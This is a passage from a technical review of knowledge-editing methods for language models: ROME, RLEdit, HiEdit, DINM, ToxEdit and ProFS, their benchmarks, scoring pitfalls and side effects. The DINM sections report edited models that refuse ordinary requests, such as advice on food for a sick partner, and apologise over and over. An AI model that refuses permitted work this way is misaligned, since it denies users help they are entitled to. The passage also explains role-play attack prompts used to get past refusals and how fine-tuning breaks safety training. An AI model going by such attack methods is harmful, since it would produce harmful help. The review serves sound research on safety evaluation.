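The limit on edits depends heavily on the combination of method and model. PMET did no visible harm to Llama 2 in 1,000 edits but broke Mistral within 20, and KN reduced Llama 2's scores to zero within ten. A company therefore can't assume that a method that was safe on another model will be safe on its own.

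The flat rows for PMET and MEND also call for some caution, because Li and colleagues measured general ability but not whether the edits had worked. An editor that changed almost nothing would produce the same result.

They also conclude that larger models and models trained to follow instructions hold up better, but their figures give this mixed support. After 50 ROME edits, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 both scored 27.0 on MMLU. After ten, the largest Pythia model had fallen from 26.2 to 2.6, while a Pythia model with a billion weights had kept its score of 25.5. With GRACE, MMLU unexpectedly fell to zero by 100 edits, even though the method leaves the original weights alone and acts only near its stored keys. The same results list an arithmetic score of 88.6% after 20 GRACE edits, which is almost certainly a misprint, since the unedited model scored 14.4%. The GRACE experiment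 needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### The evidence on safety

Li and colleagues claim that a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety, even after safety training. They used TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which measures how well it classifies statements as hateful or not.

On TruthfulQA, the instruction-following version of Mistral scored 39.2% before editing, 38.7% after 20 ROME edits and 26.4% after 50. The chat version of Llama 2 fell from 30.2% to 29.1% and then 25.0% after the same numbers of ROME edits, but still scored 29.5% after 1,000 MEND edits. Some methods therefore do lower the score, but unevenly, and ROME does so after about the same number of edits as the general collapse.

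ToxiGen is less informative. Several badly damaged models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%, which add up to 100%. Models that gave every statement the same label would produce this pattern, and that would explain why some scores rose after heavy editing. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The study gives the support company a good reason to rerun safety tests after editing, but it is weak evidence about whether the assistant would start giving out account details.

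### Training the editor with reinforcement learning

Much of the later progress comes from methods that, like MEND, train a second network to do the editing. MEND's editor network takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use for a new fact and converts it into a weight change. But MEND trains its editor on the original model, so after many edits have changed the language model, the editor's weight changes no longer fit it.

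Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, address this by training the editor on whole sequences of edits. Their method, RLEdit, treats the editor network as the agent in a reinforcement learning problem. At step *t* the agent receives the gradient for a new fact, computed on the language model in its current state. It then outputs a weight change, Δ<sub>t</sub>, and the method adds this to the model. The reward is the negative of the editing loss. In slightly simplified notation,

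$$r_t = -\Big(\sum_{i=t-k}^{t}\mu^{\,t-i}\big[-\log p_t(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid u_i)\,\|\,p_t(\cdot\mid u_i)\big)\big]+\eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\Big)$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> gives the original model's probabilities and *p<sub>t</sub>* gives them after edit *t*.

- The first term in the square brackets is small when the model gives the new answer, *y<sub>i</sub>*, a high probability.
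- The KL divergence, weighted by λ, penalises changed predictions on an unrelated prompt, *u<sub>i</sub>*.
- The sum runs over the current edit and the *k* before it, so the editor loses reward if a new edit damages recent ones. Older edits count for less. With μ at 0.5, for example, the previous edit would count half as much as the current one.
- The last term, weighted by η, penalises large weight changes.

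Training runs through the full sequence, adds up the rewards and only then adjusts the editor. It repeats this until the editor stops improving. Once trained, the editor uses one gradient to produce one weight change for each edit.

RLEdit is very different from training a language model on a reward. In RLHF, the language model is the policy and its answers are the actions. RLEdit instead trains an editor as the policy, with changes to the language model's weights as its actions and the language model as the environment. It doesn't use people's judgements of answers. Somebody has to supply each correct answer in advance, so RLEdit couldn't be used to find a good way to contradict a customer.

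RLEdit's training is also closer to ordinary training than its name suggests, because it computes directly how each of the editor's weights affects the loss. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026) uses a method nearer to trial and error, in which an agent observes only a network's weights and a reward. The agent made a small image classifier forget the digit seven, cutting accuracy on sevens from 89.6% to zero while accuracy on the other digits rose from 92.8% to 93.5%. It changed one layer, and Malik considers it infeasible for now to optimise all of a network's layers this way.

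### How far the limit has moved

Li, Jiang and colleagues made 8,000 edits from zsRE, a collection of factual questions, in 400 batches of 20. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, RLEdit reached 89.4% success on the target and AlphaEdit 86.8%. The methods differed more in locality, where RLEdit scored 44.8% and AlphaEdit 29.1%, and in speed. RLEdit took 0.22 seconds per edit, including its share of the editor's training, and AlphaEdit took 6.18 seconds. On Mistral, RLEdit reached 71.1% success and AlphaEdit 0%. AlphaEdit did well on two other models, so its result on Mistral may partly reflect its settings.

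*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by applying 8,000 edits one at a time. It also added a second network that chooses which layers to edit. For zsRE on Llama 3, this network picks six of twelve candidate matrices for each fact. Its reward is the editing reward for changing only those six minus the editing reward for changing all twelve, which is positive when the smaller edit does better.

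Both papers report results for the same model and dataset, so the results are roughly comparable. Each cell gives success on the target, then locality, in per cent.

| Method | 8,000 facts in 400 batches | 8,000 facts one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 / 29.1 | 16.2 / 3.9 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 / 44.8 | 81.4 / 42.7 |
| HiEdit | – | 82.1 / 48.4 |

AlphaEdit inserted the same number of facts in both tests, but it failed in the second, where it changed the weights 20 times as often. This suggests that the number of separate updates causes much of the damage, so a company with 20 corrections to make would do better to apply them together.

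HiEdit's advantage over RLEdit is modest here, and part of it comes from editing fewer layers. Wang and colleagues tried two editor network designs. With the design that gave lower locality on this test, RLEdit scored 27.0% on locality, editing a random half of the layers scored between 30.3% and 33.6%, and HiEdit's learned choice of layers scored 41.8%.

Another of their experiments shows why the reward should cover the whole sequence of edits. When they adjusted the layer-choosing network after every edit, the finished editor did almost nothing. Success was 36.8%, compared with 36.6% for the unedited model, and locality was 39.0%, compared with 38.6%. Judged on locality and general ability alone, the editor would have looked excellent.

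With the best methods, a model can now keep its general ability through thousands of edits, up from dozens in 2024. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 3 did about as well on six language tasks after 3,000 RLEdit edits as before them. Wang and colleagues made up to 20,000 zsRE edits. With the older methods, scores on most tasks fell sharply after 5,000 edits, while the average with HiEdit stayed close to that of the unedited model. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits with KLOD, which lowered general ability by less than two points.

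That holds for short factual answers like those the editor trained on. For zsRE, Wang and colleagues had about 20,000 training facts in the same format as the test edits. A support company with a few hundred corrections to its assistant's manner would have far less to train on, and neither team tested such edits. Li, Jiang and colleagues also left open whether an edited model can combine new facts, as it would need to do to work out a customer's refund deadline.

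### Why a high score can hide a wrong answer

Success scores can also be misleading because researchers often compute them with teacher forcing. For an answer of several tokens, they give the model the correct earlier tokens and check whether it predicts the next one. In real use, the model has to continue from whatever it has already written.

For example, the correct answer might be "No, refunds close after 30 days", which is seven tokens if each word and the comma count as one. If the edited assistant still begins with "Yes", the test replaces that with "No" and carries on. The assistant scores 86% if it predicts the other six tokens correctly, even though a customer would have received the wrong answer from the first word.

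A model that always writes its most probable token reproduces the expected answer only when every one of these predictions is correct. The average score per token is therefore an upper limit on the share of answers it would reproduce exactly, and that share can be much lower. With ten tokens per answer, 90% accuracy on each token and independent errors, the model would reproduce only 35% of the answers exactly. Exact reproduction is a strict standard, since a model may express the right answer in other words. If Wang and colleagues computed their zsRE scores in the usual way, HiEdit's 82.1% is such an upper limit.

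CounterFact's standard score is also more lenient because it counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A new answer with a probability of 2% passes if the old answer has 1%, even if the model would output something else. Wang and colleagues therefore rescored their 8,000 single edits on Llama 3, requiring each token of the new answer to be the model's most probable choice.

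| Method | Success, standard score | Success, strict score | Locality, standard score | Locality, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | 21.7 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 | 48.5 | 1.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| RLEdit | 66.4 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 10.8 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 | 45.7 | 10.8 |

Strict scoring lowers the editors' scores and changes their ranking. AlphaEdit leads on the standard score but comes well behind both trained editors on the strict one. Even HiEdit makes the new answer the model's top prediction less than a third of the time, and its strict locality score is half that of the unedited model. The strict score doesn't test free generation, where the model writes its whole answer unaided, so success in ordinary use could be even lower.

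Locality should mean that editing leaves the model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged. The zsRE test must instead compare those answers with reference answers, because the unedited model scores only 38.6%, and it would match its own earlier output. HiEdit scores 48.4%, so editing must have changed some of the answers. Perhaps thousands of short factual edits taught the model to answer in the format the test expects, in which case the higher score may well reflect an improvement rather than unchanged behaviour.

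### Searching for changes that nobody predicted

All these tests look for damage in places that researchers chose beforehand. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, let the edited and unedited models write freely and then searched the results for differences. They made ten ROME edits in sequence to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, using facts from zsRE. The search has four steps:

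1. Group prompts by topic. The researchers used 135 categories of statements about personality and values, 50 groups of openings for biographical and similar texts, and 15 groups of TruthfulQA questions.
2. Have both models respond to the same prompts.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from one group, and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
4. Give that description to another language model, together with responses it has not seen, and have it rate which of the two models each response resembles. It does not know which model wrote them.

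A description passes if the ratings separate the two models better than chance would explain. With 200 descriptions to test, some would pass by luck, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%.

Averaged over three runs, 41 of the 135 descriptions passed for personality and values, 37 of 50 for the text openings and 13 of 15 for TruthfulQA. Another language model summarised the recurring themes. The edited model often drifted off topic, notably towards politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. According to one description, it turned entertainers into political figures. It also tended to respond as if filling in an assessment, with rating scales and diagnostic labels, and was more likely to endorse domination and to justify harm or deception.

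A standard personality test showed almost no change. That test asks whether the model agrees with a statement and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Two models can favour the same token but generate quite different explanations. General benchmarks could also miss noticeable changes in the text a model writes. In the 2024 study, ten ROME edits barely changed Llama 2's MMLU score.

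The evidence that something changed is fairly strong. The search used fresh responses, hid the models' identities and gave similar results when repeated, although the number of personality and values descriptions that passed varied quite a lot between runs. The search also doesn't always find differences. When Pope and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 personality and values descriptions passed. In a separate check, they instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and the search recovered the persona in every run.

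The evidence for the particular themes is weaker. On average, a rater using a description that passed would correctly rank a random pair of responses between 63% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Descriptions also tend to combine several differences, so one that mentions both Albania and harmful advice could pass because of Albania alone, and the researchers did not test the themes separately. The topic drift has a plausible cause, since Tirana, the capital of Albania, was among the edited answers, but nothing similar explains the ethical drift. The ethical drift is worth testing directly, but the evidence for it comes from one set of ten edits to one model.

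Such a search is cheap enough for the support company to run after each round of edits. Pope and colleagues put the cost at about $0.09 per description, or roughly $18 for all 200. The search would have to use the company's own customer questions, because it finds only differences that show up in responses to its prompts. It can also miss rare failures.

### Editing in production

These experiments used research copies of openly available models, so they don't show whether any developer edits the weights of a model in public use. Li, Liu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that side effects made the existing methods impractical for production. Among other obstacles, they noted that many methods depend on settings that developers must search for anew. Making 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 also took about 120 hours on one graphics processor, though RLEdit has since made editing much faster.

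Companies usually run language models on specialised software that speeds up their answers. This software is built for standard models, which is a problem for methods that add parts to the model, such as GRACE. Li, Liu and colleagues found that one such program, vLLM, cut the time for a full MMLU run on Llama 2 from 840 minutes to 103. A company that chose GRACE would have to adapt the software to work with the codebook or give up that speed. ROME and RLEdit avoid the problem because they don't change the model's structure.

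## Removing unsafe answers with an edit from one example

ROME and similar editors use a subject, such as "the refund period", to find where to edit. A request for harmful help often has no clear subject, especially when the user surrounds it with several sentences of role play to get past the model's refusals. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed an editor for such requests, called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). It needs a single example: a harmful request, an unsafe answer and a safe one. They claimed that an edit from this one example makes a model refuse many other harmful requests, with only minor side effects.

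### How DINM works

DINM first chooses a layer. It runs the model on the safe answer and on the unsafe answer, and records the hidden state (the vector that leaves each layer) in both runs. It then picks the layer, ℓ, where the two hidden states are farthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

Wang and colleagues call this the toxic layer. In a 7-billion-weight Mistral, it was the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test examples. In the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, it was layer 29 for 1,147 examples, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. On Mistral, always editing the last layer would therefore have worked just as well as the search. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so differences between two runs can build up with depth, and a late layer may show the largest difference even if it has no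 special connection with harm.

DINM then trains the second matrix of that layer's feed-forward part, the same kind of matrix that ROME rewrites, and freezes all the other weights. It takes ten steps of gradient descent on this loss:

$$L = -c\,\log P_t(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x, s) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_t(\cdot\mid q, s)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid q, s)\big)$$

- *P*<sub>0</sub> gives the original model's probabilities and *P<sub>t</sub>* gives them after *t* steps.
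- The first term falls as the safe answer, *y*<sub>safe</sub>, becomes a more probable reply to the harmful request, *x*. The weight *c* is 0.1.
- The KL divergence penalises changes in the model's reply to one ordinary question, *q*. At the first step the model hasn't changed yet, so this term and its gradient are zero and only the safe answer affects the weights.
- The symbol *s* stands for a short instruction to give correct answers to reasonable requests. DINM adds it to the end of every user's message, in use as well as in training.

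### The SafeEdit tests

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark called SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, including insults, bias, illegal activity and privacy. The researchers combined these with 48 attack prompts they had collected. An attack prompt is text placed around a question to make the model answer it, usually by setting up a fictional role or scene. The test set pairs ten questions from each category with 15 attack prompts, which gives the 1,350 examples.

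For each example, the researchers edited a fresh copy of the model and tested it on five inputs:

1. the question and attack prompt from the edit
2. the same question with no attack prompt
3. the same question with a different attack prompt
4. a different question with the same attack prompt
5. a different question with a different attack prompt

The researchers used the first input to measure success on the target. The generalised defence rate is the average share of safe answers on the other four inputs. A classifier built from 1,800 hand-labelled answers judged which answers were safe, with about 97% accuracy. The researchers also measured the model's question answering, summarisation and the fluency of its replies to check for side effects.

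### What the edit achieved

DINM raised generalised defence from 43.51% to 86.74% on Llama 2 and from 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral. The best results from the other editors in the study were 74.04% on Llama 2 and 66.12% on Mistral. After the DINM edit, Mistral's question-answering score fell from 51.24 to 47.53, and its summarisation score fell from 16.43 to 13.01.

The researchers also tested the added instruction and the weight edit separately. The defence rates below are averages over the four generalisation tests.

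| Version | Defence, Llama 2 | Defence, Mistral | Question answering, Mistral | Summarisation, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5 | 47.3 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
| Instruction only | 65.3 | 74.3 | 40.8 | 13.3 |
| Edit only | 77.7 | 75.7 | 50.6 | 17.6 |
| Both (DINM) | 86.7 | 96.8 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

The instruction alone produced about half of the improvement in defence on both models. It also seems to account for most of the measured side effects on Mistral, since the edit alone hardly lowered question-answering scores and slightly raised summarisation scores. A company that wanted DINM's main results would have to change its prompt as well as its model.

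Defence also depended on which layer DINM edited. Averaged over all five tests, defence on Mistral was 96.55% when DINM edited the last layer and 77.57% when it edited the second-to-last layer. Editing the first layer gave 67.88%, below the 71.64% from the instruction alone. Removing the KL term made little difference to defence or question answering, so the one ordinary question it uses doesn't seem to protect much.

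The side effects also depend on which example is used for the edit. The headline scores for question answering and summarisation come from a model edited with a single example. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral with each of three examples, the question answering score fell to 44.56, 47.53 and 36.56. The headline score is the highest of these, and the average drop across the three was more than twice the drop for that example.

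The paper reports some of the damage. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions. Some of the paper's sample refusals repeat one sentence over and over, and still count as safe.

### Comparison with SFT and DPO

The researchers compared DINM with two kinds of training, SFT on safe answers and DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They measured defence on a separate test set, using plain harmful questions and new questions with new attack prompts.

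| Method | Defence, Llama 2 | Defence, Mistral | Question answering, Llama 2 | Question answering, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.93 | 47.96 | 55.15 | 51.24 |
| SFT | 81.30 | 87.53 | 54.63 | 10.25 |
| DPO | 84.20 | 93.70 | 50.14 | 6.12 |
| DINM | 92.20 | 97.12 | 51.62 | 42.88 |

DINM's score on Llama 2 may be too high, because the three separate runs in the paper's appendix average 88.23%, though that average would still put it ahead of DPO. The collapse in Mistral's question answering after SFT and DPO suggests that those training runs went badly. The researchers used default settings for both, and more careful training might have preserved far more of Mistral's question-answering ability.

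DINM's clearest advantage over SFT and DPO is that it needs fewer resources. It used one example and ten steps, while SFT and DPO used a training set of 4,050 examples. It also needed less GPU memory than either when the researchers ran all three methods on Mistral with two A800 GPUs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the source of unsafe answers, while SFT and DPO only steer the model around it. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and compared its direction with the columns of the edited matrix. By this measure, DINM made the matrix 2.72% less toxic. SFT and DPO hardly changed the matrix but did change the activations that reach it. DINM could not change those activations because it froze everything before the matrix. The only evidence for erasure is therefore the 2.72% reduction, which is slim evidence, and the researchers call the mechanism hypothetical.

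### Refusing ordinary requests

The side-effect tests in SafeEdit can miss serious damage. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a test that scores how closely a model's answers to ordinary instructions after an edit resemble its answers before. After a DINM edit, the score was 66.16 out of 100 on an instruction-following Mistral, 13.55 on Llama 2 and only 3.92 on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, even though Llama 3's question-answering score fell only from 64.83 to 62.98. In one example, when a user asked what food to give a sick girlfriend, the edited model refused and then kept repeating that it was sorry. Perhaps requests for advice trigger the new refusal more often than trivia questions do because they more closely resemble the harmful example.

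Lu and colleagues proposed their own rival method, ToxEdit, which keeps the original matrix and adds an edited copy. A small classifier uses the hidden state to route only harmful-looking requests through the copy. On Llama 3, ToxEdit reached 98.55% generalised defence and scored 95.36 for similarity on ordinary instructions. Without the classifier, the similarity score was 6.71. The edit alone seems to make the model refuse almost anything, so it needs a separate mechanism to control when it applies. Training the classifier took 6,000 prompts, so ToxEdit loses the advantage of working from one example. Like GRACE, it also changes the model's structure.

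### Answers that are safe because they are nonsense

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, retested DINM on six models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Ministral, Qwen2 and Qwen3. They noticed that a safety classifier rates an answer such as "Car. Car. Car." as safe because it contains nothing harmful. They use the term pseudo-detoxification for cases where a model appears safer only because it has stopped writing meaningful text. To detect these cases, they added a check for extreme repetition, such as an answer that consists mostly of one token or ends in a loop.

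In the first test, on 50 SafeEdit examples, DINM removed nearly all unsafe answers, but most of the models also became severely repetitive. Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2 gave safe answers without a noticeable problem.

This test used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every model. The rate matched the original paper's for Llama 2 but was 50 times the original for Mistral, so Mistral's collapse doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. Dong and colleagues therefore also tried five learning rates, with between 1 and 15 steps. Stronger edits generally reduced unsafe answers and increased repetition. At low rates, unsafe answers on Mistral fell gradually and then levelled off, but many remained. Wang and colleagues had originally obtained 95% success on the target at the lowest of these rates, which is hard to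 reconcile with this finding. The two studies used different safety judges, which may explain part of the difference.

For their remaining tests, Dong and colleagues chose the settings that gave each model the fewest failures, counting both unsafe and repetitive answers. The best settings varied widely. Mistral did best with two steps, and Qwen2 with 13 steps at ten times the learning rate. Even with these settings, results in English changed on a different set of examples, and the researchers warn that the benefit can shrink substantially. A developer would need to tune DINM for each model and then check it on fresh examples, which takes more work than running a ten-step edit.

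### Ten edits, nine languages

Attackers keep finding new ways past a model's refusals, so a developer would probably want to make more than one safety edit. Dong and colleagues edited each model ten times in sequence, using a different harmful example each time, and tested it on all ten examples after every edit. The number of failures fell steadily only on Llama 2. It should have done so on every model if the edits worked together.

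Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 became much more repetitive as edits accumulated. Ministral didn't, but it gave more unsafe answers, which suggests that the edits interfered with one another. Qwen2 improved at first, then got worse after eight edits. With only ten examples and one random order, a single answer changes the failure rate by ten percentage points, so the exact turning point is unreliable. Still, DINM caused problems in five of the six models within ten edits, while trained editors such as RLEdit can make thousands of factual edits.

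The researchers also translated 100 examples into eight languages: Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. When they edited and tested in the same language, only Qwen2 with DINM gave consistently good results. DINM worked much less well on the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral less safe in some languages. Edits in English transferred poorly to other languages on most models.

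Qwen2 was again the exception. Before editing, it gave unsafe answers to 84 of the 100 English examples and 86 of the Chinese ones. Edits in English reduced the English count to 7 and the Chinese count to 3, while edits in Chinese reduced the Chinese count to 5. Two human annotators checked these answers and agreed with the automatic judge at least 95% of the time. Each count covers only the request used in the edit or its translation, so it doesn't measure the broader defence that Wang and colleagues claimed. A company that supports customers in several languages would have to test each language separately.

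### What one example can still do

On some models, an edit from one example can make refusals much more common, even for requests unlike the example. Qwen2 is the best evidence, since its gains extended to other kinds of harmful input without the repetition seen elsewhere. The broader original claim, that one example makes a model safer with little harm to its other behaviour, doesn't hold across models. All the DINM experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about whether larger models would behave like Qwen2 or like Llama 3.

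One example works more reliably when a model has already learned to refuse and later training has weakened its refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models with safety training, damaged their refusals with further fine-tuning, and then repaired them by fine-tuning on a single refusal, using ordinary SFT rather than an edit to one layer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 originally complied with 1.5% of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmful examples it complied with 95.5%, and after the repair it complied with none. Fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries also raised the rate, to 30.9%, and the repair brought it down to zero while the summarisation score stayed at 71.3.

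The repair took one or two minutes of GPU time. It also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although the service required at least ten examples. Some companies that can't edit a model's weights themselves can therefore use the repair.

The choice of example still matters. Zhang and colleagues selected theirs from 256 candidates with an optimisation procedure. A damaged Llama 2 complied with 95.2% of harmful requests. Using any one of three general refusals as the example lowered the rate to 0.3% or less, but using a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Adding more examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably reduced performance on the task the model had been fine-tuned for.

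To explain why one example is enough, the researchers examined its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights. A few directions account for most of the gradient. This is partly expected for a short text, because each token contributes only a rank-one piece to a matrix's gradient. Better evidence comes from comparing the main directions for one general refusal with those for the whole set of candidates, which overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Different refusals therefore push the weights in much the same way, so one can be used in place of many.

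The repair seems to restore old behaviour more than it creates new behaviour. Mistral complied with 23.6% of harmful requests before the damage, 98.5% after it and 16.4% after the repair, so compliance returned to roughly its earlier level rather than to zero. If a refund update made the support assistant start giving out other people's account details, fine-tuning on one well-chosen refusal would be a quick first repair. The company would then need to check that customers could still get answers about their own accounts.

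## Removing toxicity by projection, compared with preference training

DINM needs a safe answer to imitate and ten steps of training. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) introduce ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), an edit that needs neither. ProFS compares a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic text, finds the directions in which they differ, and deletes those directions from some of the weights. The toxic text consists mostly of insults and obscenities. They argue that the edit does in one calculation roughly what DPO starts to do through training, and they tested the two side by side.

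### How the edit finds what to delete

ProFS starts with pairs of texts that open in the same way, one toxic and one not. For each layer from about the middle of the model upwards, it takes these steps:

1. Run the model on every text and record the layer's vector at the last token.
2. In each pair, subtract the non-toxic vector from the toxic one. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix.
3. Average the non-toxic vectors to get μ, which mostly reflects general language, and remove the part of every row that lies along μ. This step is centring.
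4. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD). It finds the direction that accounts for most of the rows' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to that one, and so on. Keep the first *k* directions, *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v<sub>k</sub>*.
5. Remove those directions from everything that *W*, the second matrix of the layer's feed-forward part, can output.

In symbols, with the recorded vectors as the rows of *X*,

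$$T = (X_{\text{toxic}} - X_{\text{clean}})\Big(I - \frac{\mu\mu^{\top}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\Big), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W' = (I - P)\,W$$

AlphaEdit also relies on a projection, but it uses one to protect chosen directions from an edit, whereas ProFS uses one to delete them.

To find out what each direction represents, the researchers checked which tokens it would make the model favour. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, μ matched commas and words like "the". The first two directions matched swear words and insults, but the third and fourth matched topics such as disclaimers and nations. The researchers removed two directions per layer from this model and ten per layer from each larger model.

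### A projection in three dimensions

Suppose a layer's output has three coordinates, for common words, anger and insult. The toxic texts in two training pairs are both angry and insulting. One uses more common words than its partner and the other uses fewer, so the differences are (10, 3, 4) and (−10, 3, 4). Without centring, SVD would rank (1, 0, 0) first, and the edit would delete common words. Centring turns both rows into (0, 3, 4), and SVD then returns the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The edit multiplies *W* by

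$$I - P = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.64&-0.48\\0&-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

| What the layer outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An angry insult | (5, 3, 4) | (5, 0, 0) |
| A summary of a customer's angry complaint | (5, 5, 0) | (5, 3.2, −2.4) |
| A calm, courteous reply | (5, −3, −4) | (5, 0, 0) |

The insult disappears, but the summary also loses some of its content. Its anger coordinate falls from 5 to 3.2 and its insult coordinate changes from zero to −2.4, so a support assistant might give staff a misleadingly mild account of the complaint. The courteous reply loses its courtesy because a projection deletes a whole line, not just its toxic end. ProFS has no retention term to limit such losses, which depend on which directions SVD returns and how many the developer deletes.

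### The argument that DPO removes the same directions

Uppaal and colleagues assume that a toxic text's vector is the sum of four parts: a multiple of μ, a toxic part, a context part such as the topic, and noise. Its non-toxic partner has the same context part and no toxic part. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the context part, and centring cancels μ, which leaves the toxic part plus noise. If the toxic part lies in only a few directions, SVD recovers them approximately. In the simplest case, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as 1/√*N* + 1/√*D*, where *N* is the number of pairs and *D* the number of coordinates.

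They then apply the same assumptions to DPO in a much simplified model. The probability of a next token is proportional to exp(*u*<sup>⊤</sup>*Wx*), where *x* is the vector for the text so far and *u* is the token's own output vector. When training starts from the reference model, they find that DPO's first step changes *W* by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(u_i^{\text{clean}}(x_i^{\text{clean}})^{\top} - u_i^{\text{toxic}}(x_i^{\text{toxic}})^{\top}\Big)$$

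Each toxic *x* contains a toxic part, so the DPO step subtracts toxic directions from *W*. The step also includes remnants of μ, context and noise, which shrink only as DPO averages over many pairs. SVD separates the toxic directions more directly, which is why the ProFS paper calls its method a denoised version of one DPO step.

The argument has several weak points:

- The model is linear and predicts one token, whereas in a real transformer more layers follow *W*.
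- Real pairs don't share their context exactly. In one of the paper's sample pairs, both texts are about netball associations but describe different events, and neither is toxic.
- The derivation leaves out terms from the normalising constant, which cancel only when the two *x* vectors are equal. Restoring them subtracts an average output vector from each *u*, so the general form survives.
- In the formula, the toxic directions lie on the side of *W* that receives inputs. ProFS deletes them from its outputs.

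Because of that last mismatch, the measured evidence matters more than the derivation. The researchers computed real first-step DPO gradients for GPT-2 medium and measured the share of each gradient's length that lay in the directions ProFS deletes. This share was well above the 0.04 or so expected from two random directions out of the model's 1,024, and it rose in later layers and with more preference pairs. But it stayed below 0.5, or less than a quarter of the gradient's squared length. The rest may be noise, as the researchers suggest, or may include useful changes that ProFS doesn't make.

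None of this establishes what a full DPO run does, because the vectors change after the first step and DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. DPO also makes the preferred text more probable, while a projection only deletes part of the weights. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects of DPO on four models, including the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Neurons associated with toxicity accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect, and the rest came from shifts spread across all the feed-forward neurons. Yang and colleagues nevertheless reduced toxicity further than DPO did by shifting activations along a single representation of toxicity. This gives some support to the idea that DPO's effect on toxicity is largely linear, although their method doesn't delete anything from the weights.

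The link to online reinforcement learning is weaker still, because there are no fixed preference pairs and the relevant directions can change during training. Uppaal and colleagues did not analyse or test this case.

### Toxicity, perplexity and the data required

The researchers tested five models on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and scored the continuations with a classifier. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. Each cell gives toxicity in per cent, then perplexity.

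| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 / 29.7 | 36.4 / 29.9 | 26.8 / 32.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 42.5 / 7.5 | 36.4 / 7.5 | 30.4 / 8.0 |
| Mistral after SFT | 33.5 / 8.2 | 24.0 / 8.4 | 26.0 / 8.8 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 46.5 / 14.7 | 45.3 / 14.4 | 43.5 / 13.8 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 45.3 / 13.2 | 43.7 / 14.0 | 37.4 / 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO on four of the five models, but it also gave higher perplexity on four of the five. DPO did better on the Mistral model that had already been through SFT, which is the closest of the five to a deployed assistant. Both methods kept the average score on seven general tasks within about a point of the original on the four larger models.

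ProFS had a much larger advantage with few pairs. With 50 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity to 30.6%, and DPO reduced it to 47.4%. With 500 pairs, the figures were 26.8% and 37.6%. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that DPO needs orders of magnitude more data for a similar result. Their figures don't quite show this, because DPO hardly improved between 500 and 2,000 pairs. Its training settings may have limited it more than the amount of data did.

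ProFS was also faster than DPO, taking 16 seconds compared with 187 for 500 pairs on one GPU. The two methods used similar amounts of GPU memory.

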